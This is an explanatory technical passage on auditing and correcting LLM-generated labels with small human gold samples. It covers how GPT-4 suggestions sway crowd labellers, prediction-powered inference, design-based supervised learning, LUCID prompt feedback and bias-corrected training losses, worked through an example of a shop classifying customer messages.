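*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of showing people machine labels to review, which may seem quicker than having them label unaided. Hundreds of crowd workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, and a control group saw none.

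The human majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions, even though some workers knew that the suggestions came from an AI system.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions. The control group found one theme, basing decisions on data, in four quotes, while a group that saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19.

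Agreement among reviewers wouldn't have exposed the problem, because all five workers accepted 38% of GPT-4's choices when the screen highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% in the control group. Workers also took longer with GPT-4's help, spending 66 to 79 seconds on a quote compared with 54 without it, though those with help had to rate the suggestions as well.

Some of the change may have been real improvement, because a suggestion can remind someone of a theme they overlooked. The experiment has no independent answer key, so it can't distinguish improvement from deference to the machine. The themes were also open to interpretation, and trained staff with a written rule might be harder to sway. But a plausible suggestion, such as "billing" for a question about a gift card, is easy to accept.

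The shop's auditors should therefore see only the message and the category definitions. They also shouldn't know whether a message comes from the new, changed or kept sample. If staff review suggestions to label training data faster, those labels should stay out of the gold set.

### Correcting a total with a small gold sample

Suppose the shop wants to know what share of its 200,000 messages concern returns. The teacher's labels put it at 21%, but the teacher files gift-card messages elsewhere. The 600 gold labels have no such bias, but the sample is small. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

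λ × (average machine label on unchecked messages) + average over gold messages of (gold label − λ × machine label),

where λ sets how much the machine labels count. Here a label is 1 for returns and 0 for anything else.

When λ is 1, the method takes the teacher's total and adds the difference between the staff's and the teacher's figures on the gold messages. If staff put 24% of the gold messages under returns and the teacher put 20% there, the method adds four points, which raises the estimate from the teacher's 21% to 25%.

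This estimate is more precise than one from the gold labels alone, because it uses the small sample only to estimate the teacher's mistakes. If the gift-card error is the teacher's only mistake about returns, the 95% interval is about ±1.6 points, compared with ±3.5 points for the gold labels alone. It would take about 2,900 gold labels to reach ±1.6 points without the teacher. If the teacher also made scattered mistakes about returns on another 8% of messages, the interval would widen to ±2.8 points. A poor teacher makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, and with a suitable λ the estimate is no less precise than one from the gold labels alone.

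The gold messages must be a random sample. They don't all need the same chance of selection, as long as the shop knows each message's chance. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) uses this. It trains a model to predict the gold label from the teacher's label and other features, and then calculates for each message

corrected value = prediction + (gold label − prediction) / (chance of selection),

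leaving out the second term for messages without a gold label. If a message had a one in 50 chance of selection, the prediction error on it counts 50 times. The shop can therefore check more messages from rare groups and still get an unbiased total. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), the method remains on target however wrong the prediction model and the language model's labels are.

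Both methods correct totals and averages, not individual labels. The shop would learn that returns make up about 25% of its messages, but the gift-card messages would still be labeled as billing.

The correction also does little to help measure the accuracy of a student that copies its teacher. If student and teacher agree on every message, the first part of the formula is 100% and the second subtracts the student's error rate on the gold messages. The result is just the student's accuracy on the gold messages, so the other 199,400 labels don't improve the estimate.

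### How many gold labels does the correction need?

Murugaboopathy and colleagues had human labels for 594,690 steps in mathematical solutions, and GPT-5-mini rated each step as sound or unsound. They estimated how a step's type, position, length and difficulty relate to its chance of being sound. With 200 human labels, the typical error in these estimates was 6.09 using the human labels alone and 0.84 using DSL. The errors were about equal at around 1,200 labels, and using the human labels alone gave slightly smaller errors between about 2,900 and 17,000 labels.

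The large gain at 200 labels reflects the weakness of the alternative as much as the strength of DSL. Only about 9% of the steps were unsound, so 200 labeled steps include around 17 unsound ones, far too few to estimate the effects of nine features reliably.

LUCID uses the gold labels differently and needs more of them. It measures how the teacher's ratings differ from the human ones, describes the difference in the prompt, and has the teacher rate again. For example, GPT-5-mini rated too few steps as sound, especially calculations and checks, so its prompt described that tendency. The gains held up with 1,000 human labels, but with fewer than 500, the error rates for each type of step were unreliable.

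One round of feedback made GPT-5-mini less strict but hardly any better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, and the gap between its share of sound ratings and the human share fell from 7.8 to 0.9 points. But a model that rated every step as sound would have scored 91.6%, and on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

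Telling the shop's teacher model that it labels too few messages as returns could have a similar effect. It might label more messages as returns, but not necessarily the right ones. Once an audit has found the gift-card pattern, it would be better to put the rule for gift-card messages in the prompt.

LUCID includes two safeguards that the shop could copy. It skips the correction if the initial gap is under two points or could easily be due to chance, and it reverses the correction if the gap doesn't shrink on a fresh set of 100 to 500 human labels. On a set of logic problems, the gap stayed at 4.8 points, so LUCID restored the original ratings. However, the safeguards measure only the share of each rating. In one test on web-browsing tasks, LUCID skipped a correction because the initial gap was only 0.4 points. The correction would have raised accuracy from 50.8% to 61.0%, even though it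 would have widened the gap to 38.6 points.

### Using the correction in training

The same idea can correct a training loss. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe a family of methods that minimise

loss on gold labels + λ × (loss on pseudo-labels for unchecked messages − loss on pseudo-labels for the gold messages).

Training on the pseudo-labelled archive teaches the student to file gift-card messages under billing. On the gold messages about gift cards, the subtracted term pushes the student away from billing, and the gold labels push it towards returns. On average, the result equals the loss on correct labels. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training on gold labels. Doubly robust self-training, an earlier method, sets λ to the unchecked messages' share of all messages, while PP-SSL adjusts λ during training.

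Removing the bias can leave a lot of random variation in training when gold labels are scarce. Frankel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, the random variation in each training step can't fall below S/n, where n is the number of gold labels and S is the part of the variation that the pseudo-labels can't account for. Adding more pseudo-labels doesn't lower this limit.

Their own method therefore accepts some bias. It applies only a share a of the correction for the teacher's errors. With B as the size of the bias that the pseudo-labels introduce into a training step, and a very large supply of pseudo-labels, the best share is

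a = B² / (B² + S/n).

For example, if S is 1 and B² is 0.01, the best share is 0.50 with 100 gold labels, 0.86 with 600 and 0.99 with 10,000. The method relies more on the teacher when there are fewer gold labels. Frankel and colleagues estimate the balance during training and report better results than earlier methods when human labels are scarce. They tested models of up to three billion parameters on learning which of two answers people prefer and on solving mathematics problems.

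In the shop's case, this method could leave the gift-card error in place in exchange for less random variation. B measures the bias over all messages, and an error confined to 4% of them may contribute little to it.

The unbiased versions have a different weakness. Their guarantee assumes fresh gold labels at every training step, but the shop would reuse the same few hundred. If the teacher mislabelled a gold message, the student can keep lowering the loss by making the teacher's label less and less probable for that message. A large student could memorise these messages without learning the rule about gift cards. Asano and colleagues' method, which also subtracts losses, needed an adjustment to prevent this kind of overfitting.

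A simpler approach is to correct the labels before training on them as usual. Murugaboopathy and colleagues trained small models to judge solution steps, using either GPT-5-mini's raw ratings or the probabilities from DSL's prediction model. Compared with the raw ratings, training on the DSL probabilities halved the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and the model's top-ranked solution was correct 1.8 percentage points more often. But when the models had to give a yes-or-no answer, all of them, including one trained on human labels, rated every step as sound.
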